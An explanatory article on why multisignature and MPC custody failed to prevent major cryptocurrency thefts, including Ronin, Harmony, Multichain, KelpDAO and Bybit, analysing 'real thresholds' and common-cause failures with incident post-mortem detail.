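# Failures of multisignature and MPC custody in cryptocurrency thefts

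## How multisignature wallets and split keys are meant to stop theft

Cryptocurrency custody is the safekeeping of the secret keys that control digital coins. Exchanges, investment funds and bridges (services that carry coins from one blockchain to another) keep large sums behind such keys, and a thief who copies the right key can spend everything it controls. Custodians therefore often require several people or machines to take part in signing before money moves. They do this mainly in two ways. A multisignature wallet requires signatures from a set number of separate keys before it releases funds. MPC custody uses multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography, to divide one key into shares whose holders jointly produce a single signature. Thieves have still got past such arrangements at the Ronin bridge in 2022, at the exchange Bybit in 2025, and at Binance, THORChain and Chainflip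 in 2026.

### Keys, signatures and finality

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and update by agreed rules. On Ethereum, an ordinary account begins with a private key, a random number written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Software derives a public key from the private key, and a shorter address from the public key, and nobody has a practical way to reverse these steps. To make a payment, the owner's software combines the private key with the payment details to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature without knowing the private key, and the check fails if someone has altered the amount or the recipient.

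Coins always stay on the ledger. Ethereum.org's guide *Ethereum accounts* points out that an owner holds a private key, which gives custody of the funds. A signature proves only that the signer had the key, not that they had any right to it. The protocol therefore cannot tell a thief with a copied key from the owner. Decentralized Thoughts' *Finality Is in the Eye of the Behodler* (2025) raises the same problem for a future quantum computer that could work out private keys from published transactions.

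The victim also can't call a bank to stop the transfer. When someone sends a signed Ethereum transaction, a computer on the network checks that the account has enough money and the signature is valid, then passes the transaction on. Every 12 seconds, the protocol picks one validator (a participant who has deposited ether, Ethereum's coin, as a bond) to propose a block of transactions, and other validators re-execute the block and vote on it. The first block in each set of 32 of these 12-second slots, which lasts 6.4 minutes, is a checkpoint. Once validators with at least two-thirds of all deposited ether have voted to link two checkpoints, the earlier one becomes final. Undoing it would cost an attacker at least a third of all deposited ether, according to ethereum.org's *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*.

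Before a block is final, a reorganization of the chain can still drop a transaction. *The Engineer's Guide to Blockchain Finality* (2023), by the security firm Trail of Bits, described two programs that misjudged when Ethereum blocks had become final. But a robbed custodian cannot order a reorganization, and in practice it has to hope that someone else, such as an exchange where the thief tries to cash out, will freeze the coins. The network does not check whether the owner wanted the payment, so any protection has to act before a valid signature exists or be part of the rules that the ledger enforces.

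### Multisignature wallets

A multisignature wallet on Ethereum is a contract account, which has no private key and moves money only as its published code directs. The widely used contract maintained by the Safe project stores a list of owners, each of whom has an ordinary address and private key, and a threshold, which is the number of owners who must approve a transaction. With five owners and a threshold of three, the quorum is 3 of 5.

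A payment begins as a draft that names the recipient, the amount and any instructions for other contracts. Software condenses the draft into a short fingerprint, or hash, and each approving owner signs that hash on a separate device. Somebody then submits the draft and the collected signatures together. The contract recomputes the hash from the submitted details, checks that every signer is a current owner, validates each signature and counts them. The signatures must be sorted by owner address so that the contract can easily detect an owner who has signed more than once. If the count reaches the threshold, the payment goes through, and if any check fails, the whole transaction reverts. Replacing an owner or lowering the threshold requires a transaction that passes the same checks. On Bitcoin, the ledger's own scripting rules can count the signatures without a separate contract.

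Anyone can look up the wallet owners' addresses and the threshold, and can see afterwards which owners signed a transaction. This helps auditors, but it also shows a thief which keys to target.

To save on fees, Safe keeps a proposed payment and the owners' confirmations off the blockchain until the payment is executed. Owners therefore review the payment in ordinary software, and the contract cannot check what that software showed them. Owners can also enable modules, which are extra contracts that may move funds without any owner signatures, so a flaw in one module can let a thief bypass the signature threshold.

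### MPC custody

MPC custody usually relies on a threshold-signature scheme, in which several parties who hold shares of one key produce one ordinary signature without ever assembling the key. The scheme builds on a 1979 idea for splitting a secret into shares so that, for example, any three of five recover it but any two reveal nothing. Pooling three shares to sign would put the whole key on one machine, where an intruder could copy it, so each party computes with its own share and the parties combine only the results. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a 2019 report from the US standards institute, gives a simple example using RSA signatures, in which three shares add up to the key and the three partial results multiply into a normal signature. ECDSA, the signature method behind most Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts, is harder to split and needs a much more intricate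 protocol, which has itself been a source of leaks.

The parties can create the shares together, in which case the full key never exists anywhere. Or a trusted dealer can make the key and hand out the shares, in which case the full key existed once, on the dealer's machine. To make a payment, a quorum of parties exchanges several rounds of messages to produce one signature. According to *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), security lasts as long as the number of corrupted parties stays within a set limit. NIST has not yet settled on recommended schemes, and in October 2026 it was still hearing preview talks from teams that plan to submit one.

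On the blockchain, an MPC transaction looks like a payment from a single key. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), the method works on any chain that accepts the signature type, and custodians can often change their approval policies without making changes on the blockchain. Cobo, which sells MPC custody, lists privacy as a benefit in *MPC Wallet vs. Multisig Wallet*, since outsiders cannot see how many parties approved a transfer or what the threshold was, but it concedes that the audit trail then depends on the provider. Safe, a multisignature wallet provider, uses the same facts in *MPC Wallet vs Multisig* to argue for its own approach, saying that a multisignature wallet relies on code anyone can verify, while MPC custody relies on systems that nobody can fully verify from the blockchain.

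The custodian BitGo writes in *Wallet Technology* that it uses both designs, depending on the blockchain, and considers them equally secure. That seems right if the only danger is a thief collecting keys one at a time, since a two-of-three threshold requires the thief to obtain two keys or shares under either design. But a multisignature contract enforces its threshold on the ledger, whereas in MPC custody the threshold exists only in how the parties made and guard the shares. Anyone who rebuilds the MPC key has an ordinary key that the ledger will accept.

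THORChain is a network for swapping coins between blockchains, and its node operators hold shares of the keys to its vaults. Before signing an outgoing payment, each node simulates it and refuses to sign if the payment would leave the vault short. This check never ran in a May 2026 theft because the thief had rebuilt one vault's key and signed alone (THORChain, 2026).

The two designs can also be combined. According to Safe's documentation, an owner of a multisignature wallet can be an MPC wallet. That owner's signature then requires a quorum of its own.

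### Hot and cold wallets

Custodians also divide their money by how quickly they need access to it. The SEC's *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a staff bulletin from the US securities regulator, defines a hot wallet as one connected to the internet and a cold wallet as, typically, a physical device that is not. A private investor's cold wallet may be a USB drive or a sheet of paper. An exchange pays customers' withdrawals from its hot wallet around the clock, often using servers that sign transactions automatically. It keeps its reserves in a cold wallet, where the keys are offline and people must act to move the funds.

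Hot and cold wallets can both require a quorum, but the signers differ. Five servers in a hot wallet may all sign whatever one upstream system sends them, while five people with hardware devices in a cold wallet can refuse a transaction if they can see what it does.

### One payment from request to settlement

In *Evolving Bitcoin Custody*, Swambo (2023) argues for treating custody as a whole system of technology, people and processes. Even a routine transfer, such as an exchange topping up its hot wallet from a cold wallet with a 3-of-5 quorum, involves all three.

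An employee enters a recipient and an amount into the signing service, the internal system that accepts transaction requests and has the keys or shares sign them. A policy engine, software that checks each request against rules such as spending limits and approved addresses, may reject the request. The threshold does not protect this step, because an intruder with the employee's login or control of the signing service can request a payment just as the employee can. NIST's 2019 report treats clients who request signatures as outside the set of parties that the threshold counts, and allows the same for "brokers" that relay messages between them. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), a paper promoting a vendor's own wallet system, similarly argues that splitting a key reduces single-key failures but does not establish who has the authority to cause a signature.

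The service then turns the request into a signing payload, the exact data that the keys will sign, and shows the key holders a description of it. An attacker who controls the software between the payload and the description can make the two differ. A careful holder compares them on a hardware device, but many devices cannot show a complex payload in readable form. Approving a payload without being able to read it is called blind signing. The threshold does not help if all the holders read the same false description, as happened at Bybit.

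Requiring three keyholders to approve a payment gives some protection against theft, because a single bribed or careless keyholder cannot send the money out. How much protection it gives depends on whether each keyholder checks the payment separately or approves it because colleagues already have.

Multisignature wallets and MPC custody are both designed to protect the signing step. If signing requires at least three of five keys or shares, a thief who has only two cannot spend the funds. In MPC custody, this holds only if the signing software leaks no information about the shares while it runs.

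Anyone who has the finished signatures can broadcast them to the network without holding any secret. At settlement, a multisignature contract enforces the threshold again by counting the signatures before it releases the funds. For an MPC wallet, the network checks one signature against one public key. The transfer is final some minutes later.

### What independence is worth

The case for a quorum assumes that the key holders fail independently, meaning that a break-in at one does not make a break-in at another more likely. A calculation with illustrative percentages shows how much depends on this assumption.

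Take five holders, a threshold of three, and a 5% chance over some period that a thief compromises any given holder. The thief needs three, four or all five of them:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The quorum cuts the chance of theft more than fortyfold, from 5% with a single key to about 0.12%. But according to NIST's report, every extra share is another target, and with a low threshold a split key can be easier to attack than a single key. With ten holders and a threshold of two, for example, the chance of theft is 8.6%.

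A 2% chance of one event that defeats all five holders at once, such as a malicious update to the wallet software they all use, would raise the total to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1%. That is about 18 times the earlier figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the shared event, so a larger quorum barely reduces it. Requiring all five signatures would cut the independent risk to about one in three million, but the total would fall only from 2.1% to 2.0%, and losing any one key would permanently lock up the money. Halving the chance of the shared event would reduce the total to 1.1%.

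Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly independent parts at once. The term comes from fields such as nuclear safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reported that most recent plant studies had found these failures to be significant contributors to the risk of core damage. It told analysts to look for what components have in common, including design, manufacturer, location and maintenance procedures, and to check whether different components contain identical parts. In custody, five hardware devices from five makers still have a part in common if their owners all read transactions from one website. The comparison with power plants probably understates the risk in custody, because a thief deliberately looks for the shared part,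 whereas pumps and valves fail by accident.

The stated quorum can therefore be a poor guide to what a thief has to do. A better guide is the real threshold, the smallest number of separate compromises that yields a valid signature. In the first calculation, the real threshold is three. It falls to two if a single administrator keeps two of the five keys on one laptop, and to one if one malicious update can defeat every holder, although the wallet still requires three signatures. The real threshold does not measure how difficult each compromise is, so a wallet with a real threshold of one may still be hard to rob.

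## Quorums that needed fewer break-ins than they claimed: Ronin, Harmony and others

The clearest examples of a low real threshold come from bridges. A typical bridge locks coins in a contract on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. When a customer returns the tokens, a group of validators (on a bridge, the computers that report what happened on the other chain) sign a withdrawal message, and the contract releases the coins once enough of them have signed. Because the contract cannot check the other chain itself, anyone who gathers enough signatures can withdraw coins without returning any tokens.

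### Ronin

Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. In March 2022 the bridge between Ronin and Ethereum required signatures from five of its nine validators to approve a deposit or withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four validators, one too few to approve a withdrawal alone. Another belonged to Axie DAO, a decentralized autonomous organization (a group that manages shared funds through members' votes) associated with the game.

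The attack began with a fake job offer, according to anonymous people familiar with the matter who spoke to The Block in July 2022. Recruiters for a company that did not exist approached Sky Mavis staff, through LinkedIn according to one source. One engineer went through several rounds of interviews, received an extremely generous offer as a PDF and downloaded it. The file let spyware into Ronin's systems, and the attackers then took over four validators. *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis's April 2022 post-mortem, gives less detail. Of this account, it confirms only that attackers compromised one employee, who had since left, and used that access to enter the company's network and reach the validators.

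The intruders got the fifth signature through a permission that nobody had revoked. In November 2021, Axie Infinity had so many users that Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO to help it distribute free transactions, on which players paid no network fee. Axie DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist that let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but Sky Mavis stayed on the list. Three months later, the intruders found that the server handling the free transactions could still obtain a signature from Axie DAO's validator.

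The attacker may never have held Axie DAO's private key. The post-mortem counts it among the five keys the attacker controlled, but the detailed account describes only a server that returned the signature. The bridge contract would have accepted the signature either way.

On 23 March the intruders forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital coin pegged to the US dollar. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* valued the loss at roughly $625 million. The FBI later attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization.

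Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, on 29 March, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. The company admitted in the post-mortem that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows. The delay gave the thieves time to move the coins before any exchange knew to look for them, although an earlier alarm could not have reversed the transfers.

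The thieves got all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis, so Ronin's real threshold was one break-in. If Axie DAO had withdrawn the permission in December, they would also have had to break into at least one other validator. Forgetting to revoke the permission only prolonged this weakness. The bridge was probably just as exposed in November, when both organizations were using the arrangement as intended, because Sky Mavis's systems could already obtain five signatures.

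### Harmony's Horizon bridge

Harmony, another blockchain, lost about $100 million from its Horizon bridge in June 2022. The bridge needed signatures from only two of its five validators. The thief stole two private keys, according to Halborn, a blockchain security firm. Harmony had contacted another security firm, PeckShield, for help, and its chief executive, Xuxian Jiang, told Fortune (2022) that the theft seemed to be due to a key compromise.

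Harmony said in a statement quoted by Security Affairs that it stored the keys itself and encrypted each one twice, with a passphrase and with a key management service (a system that decrypts data for authorized callers). No single machine had access to more than one key in readable form. The attacker still decrypted some of the keys, including the ones that signed the fraudulent transfers.

These precautions work well against someone who steals a disk or breaks into one server, but much less well against someone who can move around the company's network. A validator has to sign at any hour without anyone typing a passphrase, so the server presumably had some automatic way to obtain its key in readable form. An intruder who controlled the server could obtain the key the same way, then do the same on the next machine. If one administrator's account could reach every server, spreading the keys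 over several machines would have made more work for the thief but would not have required a second break-in.

No one has disclosed whether this is what happened. Rekt's *Harmony Bridge* said it was unknown how the attacker got the two keys and mentioned speculation that they were stored on servers in plain text, which Harmony's statement contradicts. The fullest reconstruction is in *Kill Chain*, a newsletter article. Drawing on Harmony's description, it says the attacker phished a developer, who installed malicious software, then gained access to Harmony's internal infrastructure and finally to at least two validator keys. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus, but according to the article, none of the organizations that did so gave details of the method. The public therefore does not know how the attacker obtained the passphrases or what permissions the key management service required.

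Stealing from Harmony took at most two break-ins, the number its stated quorum implied, and probably only one, since a single phished developer seems to have led to both keys. Harmony said it discovered the theft on the morning of 23 June, according to Blockworks' *Harmony’s Cross-Chain Horizon Bridge Hacked for $100M*. By Rekt's count, Harmony announced the theft more than 14 hours after the first funds moved.

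### Multichain and Orbit Chain

Multichain, another bridge operator, used MPC custody in which several node operators nominally took part in signing. On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took its chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home. The rest of the team then contacted the node operators and learned that someone had revoked the operators' access to their servers. According to the company's July 2023 statement, which Binance carried on its website, all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in to it.

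On 4 June, Zhaojun's family used information stored on his home computer to get into the cloud account and gave Multichain's engineers limited access for repairs, The Chain Bulletin reported. About $130 million left the bridge on 6 and 7 July. Multichain noticed on 7 July and called the transfer abnormal. Around $107 million more moved on 9 and 10 July. Multichain said an unknown party made the first transfer and Zhaojun's sister made the second to try to preserve the assets, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*. Blockworks' *Multichain* instead attributed the first outflow to Zhaojun and his sister. Police later detained the sister, and Multichain closed.

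None of this required breaking the cryptography. MPC keeps the key shares mathematically separate, but whoever controls a cloud account can usually restart its servers, copy their disks and decide who logs in, so the real threshold at Multichain was one account. This version of events deserves some caution because it comes from a team with a reason to say that someone else controlled the money, though it fits the operators' sudden loss of access. A quorum should also keep a system running when one person disappears, but a single arrest locked out every Multichain operator.

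Customers had little chance of spotting the problem beforehand, because even a published list of operators would not have shown who paid for the servers.

Orbit Chain, a South Korean bridge, had a quorum that looked much stronger, at 7 of 10, but it lost $81.5 million on 31 December 2023. The pseudonymous researcher officer_cia said the attacker had gained access to seven of the ten signers, according to Blockworks' *$80M lost in first hack of 2024*. CryptoSlate's *Orbit Chain confirms hack estimated at $81M* reported that the project said it confirmed "unidentified access" late that day, and that it announced the attack on 1 January.

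Ozys, the company that developed the bridge, later accused its former chief information security officer of deliberately weakening the firewall. In a statement quoted in Rekt's *Orbit Bridge*, Ozys said the officer made the change in November, two days after deciding to leave. The Block's *Former Ozys security chief accused of sabotaging firewall* (2024) reported that Ozys was suing the officer for damages and looking into whether Lazarus was responsible. If all the signers were behind that firewall, weakening it could explain how an attacker reached seven of them.

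However, the official investigation did not establish either stolen validator keys or a contract flaw as the cause, and it did not conclusively tie the firewall changes to the theft, according to Bridge Incident Registry's *Orbit Bridge 2024 Ethereum vault exploit*. Some observers suggested a replay bug, which would have let an attacker reuse an old approval without stealing any keys. Nobody has shown what Orbit Chain's real threshold was, so it is an uncertain example of a large quorum failing.

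### KelpDAO and the Safe role permission

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether that its customers deposited. It moved rsETH between blockchains with software from LayerZero, which lets each project using it choose how many verifiers must confirm a transfer. On 18 April 2026 thieves took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from KelpDAO's bridge. The withdrawal needed approval from only one verifier, which LayerZero ran.

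That verifier had its own quorum. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), several servers each read the source blockchain and sign what they find, and a contract counts their signatures. The thieves corrupted the information that the servers read, so the servers signed a transfer that had never taken place, even though none of the signing keys had been stolen.

The attackers prepared for six weeks. On 6 March they persuaded a LayerZero developer to copy a malicious code repository, which installed two backdoors on the developer's laptop. They stole session keys, the tokens that keep a user logged in, and from 30 March used them to enter LayerZero's cloud systems. LayerZero required multi-factor authentication, but a stolen session key can let an intruder in without repeating that check. The attackers then altered two of the company's RPC nodes, the servers that report the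 state of a blockchain. The altered nodes sent false data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools.

LayerZero's servers also consulted outside RPC providers, whose answers would have revealed the fraud. At 16:30 UTC on 18 April the attackers flooded those providers with traffic. The verifier then relied on the nodes that still worked, as its designers had intended for an ordinary outage, but both of those nodes were supplying false data. This fallback rule reduced the number of sources the attackers needed to corrupt, and at 17:35 they withdrew the money.

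The session keys of one developer opened the way to both altered nodes, even though the nodes ran on separate clusters in separate regions. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, stressed that they had no direct connection to each other. Keeping machines far apart helps if a data centre catches fire, but it does little against a thief who has the login of someone who maintains them all.

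LayerZero and Kelp blamed each other for the single verifier. LayerZero first said that Kelp had ignored its advice to use several. Kelp answered that one verifier was LayerZero's documented default and that LayerZero had confirmed it as appropriate, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit*. LayerZero later added in its incident report that Kelp had required two verifiers before lowering the number to one. In an apology on 8 May, LayerZero (2026) accepted that it should not have let its verifier serve alone for high-value transfers. Both companies agree that compromising one verifier was enough for the theft. About 47% of LayerZero applications used a similar arrangement at the time, according to figures from the data firm Dune cited by ForkLog.

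Changing the number of verifiers did not require a quorum either. According to the incident report, Kelp's settings were controlled by an ordinary Ethereum account, which has one private key. LayerZero now recommends putting such settings behind a multisignature wallet. There is no evidence that the thieves changed Kelp's settings, but even if Kelp had required two verifiers, a thief with that key could have lowered the requirement before attacking.

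Kelp reacted much faster than Sky Mavis had. On the day of the theft, it announced in a post quoted by the news site Parameter that it had paused its rsETH contracts.

A wallet's own permissions can also bypass its quorum. In November 2026 a thief drained $6.45 million from a Safe wallet in which a role permission let one key act alone. Adding owners or requiring more signatures would not have changed that key's power.

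### Would a larger quorum have helped?

The obvious response to these thefts is that the custodians should have required more signatures. Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis drew the same conclusion after the Ronin theft, saying it would require signatures from eight of nine validators and add more validators.

Whether this helps depends on how many signatures a thief can collect in each break-in. To estimate the real threshold, group the signatures that one break-in would yield, start with the largest group, and keep adding groups until the total reaches the quorum. At Ronin, the largest group had five signatures, four from Sky Mavis and one from Axie DAO. Assume that a different party ran each of the other four validators and that all four were equally separate from Sky Mavis. With a quorum of eight, the thieves would have needed Sky Mavis's group and three others:

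5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8

The larger quorum would have helped Ronin a good deal by raising the number of separate break-ins needed from one to four, or to five if the old permission had also been revoked. But the bridge would have stopped working whenever two validators were offline, whereas under the old rule it could lose four and keep running.

Adding validators is less certain to help. Sky Mavis increased the number to 11 soon after the theft and aimed for 21 within three months. At roughly the same proportion as before, the quorum would then be 12 of 21. If outsiders ran all 12 new validators separately, a thief with the original five signatures would need seven more break-ins, making eight in all. If Sky Mavis ran them on its existing network, one break-in would still be enough, because it would yield 17 signatures. The post-mortem presents additional validators as the fix for the vulnerability,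 but they would not by themselves remove a forgotten permission.

A higher quorum at Harmony would probably only have delayed the theft. The company stored the keys itself, and an attacker who had already decrypted two would have had to decrypt two or three more, which might have given someone longer to notice. A higher quorum would have forced a second break-in only if Harmony had given some of the keys to people or companies whose systems its own staff could not reach.

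A larger quorum would not have helped Multichain, because whoever controls a cloud account controls every node under it, however many there are. It is unclear whether one would have helped Orbit Chain until someone establishes how the money left, but its 7-of-10 quorum was already demanding.

The KelpDAO theft shows that it matters where extra signatures come from. More signers inside LayerZero's verifier would have read the same false data and approved the same false transfer, as would a second verifier that rented its data from LayerZero's nodes. A second required verifier run by another company with its own RPC nodes would very likely have stopped the theft. LayerZero's contracts reject a transfer if any required verifier fails to confirm it, so the attackers would have had to deceive both companies at the same time. This reasoning holds even though LayerZero, which made the argument,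 had an interest in shifting some of the blame to Kelp.

LayerZero has since stopped its verifier from acting alone, and the verifier now needs agreement among RPC sources from different providers, hosting environments and regions. The company is also writing a second version of its verification software in another programming language and plans to require both versions to agree. That should make it harder to corrupt every server with one piece of malware, though it would not help if the same staff login could alter both versions. LayerZero is also raising the threshold on the multisignature wallet that controls its protocol settings from 3 of 5 signers to 7 of 10. Each signer has its own program for spotting suspicious transactions and does not share its criteria with the other signers or the company, so a thief cannot learn from one signer how to get past the rest.

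Very large quorums can fail too. Chainflip required 100 of 150 validators to sign, yet in 2026 a thief took $12 million with a transaction signed by the protocol's key, as White reported in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*.

The table compares the stated quorums with the real thresholds, as far as the published evidence allows.

| Case | Stated quorum | Real threshold | Main reason |
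|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | 1 | Sky Mavis's systems could obtain five signatures |
| Harmony, June 2022 | 2 of 5 | At most 2, probably 1 | Harmony stored the keys itself |
| Multichain, July 2023 | Several MPC nodes | 1 | One cloud account controlled the servers |
| Orbit Chain, December 2023 | 7 of 10 | Unknown | Investigators did not establish the cause |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | 1 of 1 verifier, with several signers inside it | 1 | The signers relied on the same corrupted data |
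| Safe wallet, November 2026 | The owners' quorum | 1 | A role permission bypassed the quorum |

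## The Bybit theft: signers shown a false transaction

In the KelpDAO theft, honest servers had all read the same false data, so they signed a transfer that had never taken place. Three people at the exchange Bybit had been deceived in a similar way fourteen months earlier. On 21 February 2025, they approved what looked like a routine transfer out of Bybit's Ethereum cold wallet. The payload they signed gave an attacker control of the wallet, although nobody had stolen a signing key.

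BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) lists the five transfers that emptied the wallet. They took 401,346 ether, 90,375 stETH, 15,000 cmETH and 8,000 mETH (three tokens that represent staked ether), plus 90 USDT. *RiskTagger* (2025), a paper on tracing laundered coins, values the stolen assets at about $1.4 billion, three quarters of it in plain ether. Other estimates put the total at $1.5 billion. Either figure makes it the largest known cryptocurrency theft.

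### From a developer's laptop to the signing page

Bybit kept these reserves in a Safe contract that required three signatures. Each signer had a Ledger, a hardware device that stores a private key and signs what a connected computer sends to it. The signers read and approved payments in Safe{Wallet}, Safe's web interface, and their browsers downloaded its code from storage that Safe rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The keys stayed offline, but the signers' description of each payment came from a website. For this reason, de Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines (2025) put "cold wallet" in quotation marks in *The Bybit/Safe Hack*. They write for Dfns, a custody vendor that competes with Safe.

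The break-in began at Safe on 4 February, when a developer whom the company calls Developer1 added files from a malicious Docker project (software packaged with what it needs to run) to a Mac. The project posed as a stock-investment simulator, according to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* summarizes the findings Safe released on 6 March after investigating with the security firm Mandiant. Nobody has established how the attackers approached Developer1, but in an earlier case the same group used Telegram to ask an exchange's developer for help with a faulty Docker project.

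By the next day the attackers were inside Safe's AWS account. Safe required developers to repeat multi-factor authentication every 12 hours, and the attackers tried and failed to register an authentication device of their own. Instead, they used malware on the developer's laptop to copy session tokens while a session was active, exploiting the same weakness that LayerZero's intruders exploited in 2026. Their access therefore depended on the developer's own logins. This may also have helped them, since they worked during the developer's normal hours and went unnoticed until the theft, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

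The attackers spent 5 to 17 February exploring the AWS account. On 18 February they deployed two contracts on Ethereum, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. The next day, at 15:29:25 UTC, they appear to have replaced one of the JavaScript files that a browser runs to operate the page. That timestamp comes from a forensic report quoted by Richardson (2025) in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*. The altered file stayed on Safe's site for two days, until Bybit needed to top up its hot wallet.

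*RiskTagger* puts the fraudulent transaction at 14:13:35 UTC on 21 February. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reported that the attackers uploaded clean copies of the script two minutes after the transaction went through. The article drew on interim findings from Sygnia, a forensic firm that Bybit had hired.

The attackers cleaned up too late to hide their method. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had saved the altered page on 19 February, and Sygnia found the same code on every computer that Bybit's signers had used for the transaction. There is less evidence about other parts of the attack. Safe said the attackers had taken steps to erase their traces, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, which rebuilt parts of the attack in a laboratory, lists Developer1's AWS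 permissions as unknown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Safe's production system one developer could change.

### What the altered script did

The inserted code was a few lines long. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), written for the security firm NCC Group, reproduces the code and explains its steps. The code acted only if the wallet's address was one of two on a list and the proposed payment was ordinary. The first address was Bybit's cold wallet. Sygnia thought the second probably belonged to the attackers, who may have used it for a rehearsal. The page worked normally for every other Safe customer.

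When a Bybit signer clicked to approve a payment, the script saved a copy of the transaction, overwrote five of its fields and sent the altered version to the signer's device. Once the signer approved, the script restored the original details and attached the new signature to them. It also restored the details if signing failed, so the page would have looked normal after a refusal.

Safe's server now held a genuine-looking transfer with a signature made for different data. The server should have rejected this mismatch, but Rivas and colleagues infer from the attack's success that it did not. They found that a later version of the server does reject such mismatches. When the second signer opened the page, they therefore saw the original transfer, and the same substitution took place.

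The contract counts signatures only if they all cover the same transaction. The attackers wrote fixed values into the five fields and left the rest unchanged, so each signer's browser produced the same altered transaction. If Bybit had tried to execute the transfer shown on the page, the contract would have rejected it. But signatures sent to Safe's server are effectively public, so the attackers submitted the altered transaction to Ethereum themselves.

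### The payload, field by field

A Safe transaction has ten relevant fields. The first four determine what the wallet does: *to* is the target address, *value* is the amount of ether to send, *data* holds instructions for a contract at that address, and *operation* selects an ordinary call (0) or a delegate call (1). *SafeTxGas* reserves computing effort for the action. Four more fields cover an optional refund to whoever submits the transaction, and the *nonce* is a counter that prevents anyone from executing the same approval twice.

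| Field | What the signers saw on the web page | What they signed |
|---|---|---|
| to | Bybit's hot wallet, 0xf89d…aA40 | The attackers' contract, 0x9622…7242 |
| value | About 13,000 or 30,000 ether (accounts differ) | 0 |
| data | Empty | transfer(0xbDd0…9516, 0) |
| operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a delegate call |
| safeTxGas | 45,745 | 45,746 |
| Refund fields and nonce | As proposed | The same |

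The middle column is partly reconstructed. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last of the three to sign, said all the signers saw the correct address and URL. The operation must have been 0, because the script ignored any other value. The empty data field and the gas figure come from a genuine transfer of 30,000 ether that Bybit made on 3 February. De Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines also give 30,000 ether for the transfer on 21 February, while the Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias, relaying Zhou's account, put it at roughly 13,000.

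The signed *data* field is a string of 136 hexadecimal characters. The first eight, a9059cbb, identify a function called "transfer" that takes an address and an amount. Almost every token on Ethereum has a function with that name and form. The rest supplies an address and the number zero. Someone who decoded the field would have seen what looked like a transfer of no tokens to an unfamiliar address. CertiK thinks the attackers chose the name deliberately, because a function called "upgrade" might have alarmed a signer.

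### How one storage slot gave away the wallet

A contract on Ethereum has its own code, balance and storage, which is a series of numbered slots for data. In an ordinary call, one contract calls a function in another, and the function works on the second contract's storage. In a delegate call, the first contract runs the second contract's code as though it were its own, so that code can rewrite the first contract's storage and spend its money.

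Safe wallets use delegate calls in normal operation. Bybit's wallet was a proxy, a small contract that held the coins and settings but had almost no logic. It passed every request by delegate call to an implementation contract, which contained the rules for checking signatures. The proxy stored the implementation contract's address in slot 0 and the signature threshold, which was 3, in slot 4.

The theft then took place in four steps:

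1. The attackers submitted the altered payload with the three signatures, and the proxy passed it to Safe's genuine implementation.
2. The implementation recomputed the hash and found three valid signatures from current owners.
3. Because *operation* was 1, it borrowed the "transfer" function from the attackers' contract and ran it on the wallet's own storage.
4. That function moved no tokens. It simply wrote the address in its first argument, 0xbDd0…9516, into slot 0.

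From then on the wallet ran the attackers' implementation. Its two functions, sweepETH and sweepERC20, sent the wallet's holdings to any address the caller chose without requiring a signature. Slot 4 still held the number 3, but no code read it any more. If *operation* had been 0, the function that made this change would have written to slot 0 of the attackers' own contract and left Bybit's wallet untouched.

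The required number of signers had signed the transaction that replaced all of the wallet's rules, so the contract worked as its designers intended. Blockchain audits concentrate on contract code, and an audit of this code would have found no bug in the signature check.

Within a week of the theft, the FBI blamed North Korea in a public notice, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), and called the activity TraderTraitor. Safe and Mandiant reached the same conclusion. Many other accounts attribute the theft to the Lazarus Group, which the FBI held responsible for the Ronin theft. In August 2026 Bybit (2026) announced that it had sued North Korea and Lazarus in a US federal court and obtained an order freezing some of the stolen coins. By then it had recovered about $48.4 million, roughly 3% of the loss, and exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million.

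### Why three signers with hardware devices did not help

The three signers used separate devices, and none of the devices leaked its key. But all three relied on the same web page to see what they were approving, so whoever controlled that page could mislead them all at once. This was a common-cause failure, in which a single intrusion at Safe was enough to obtain three valid signatures.

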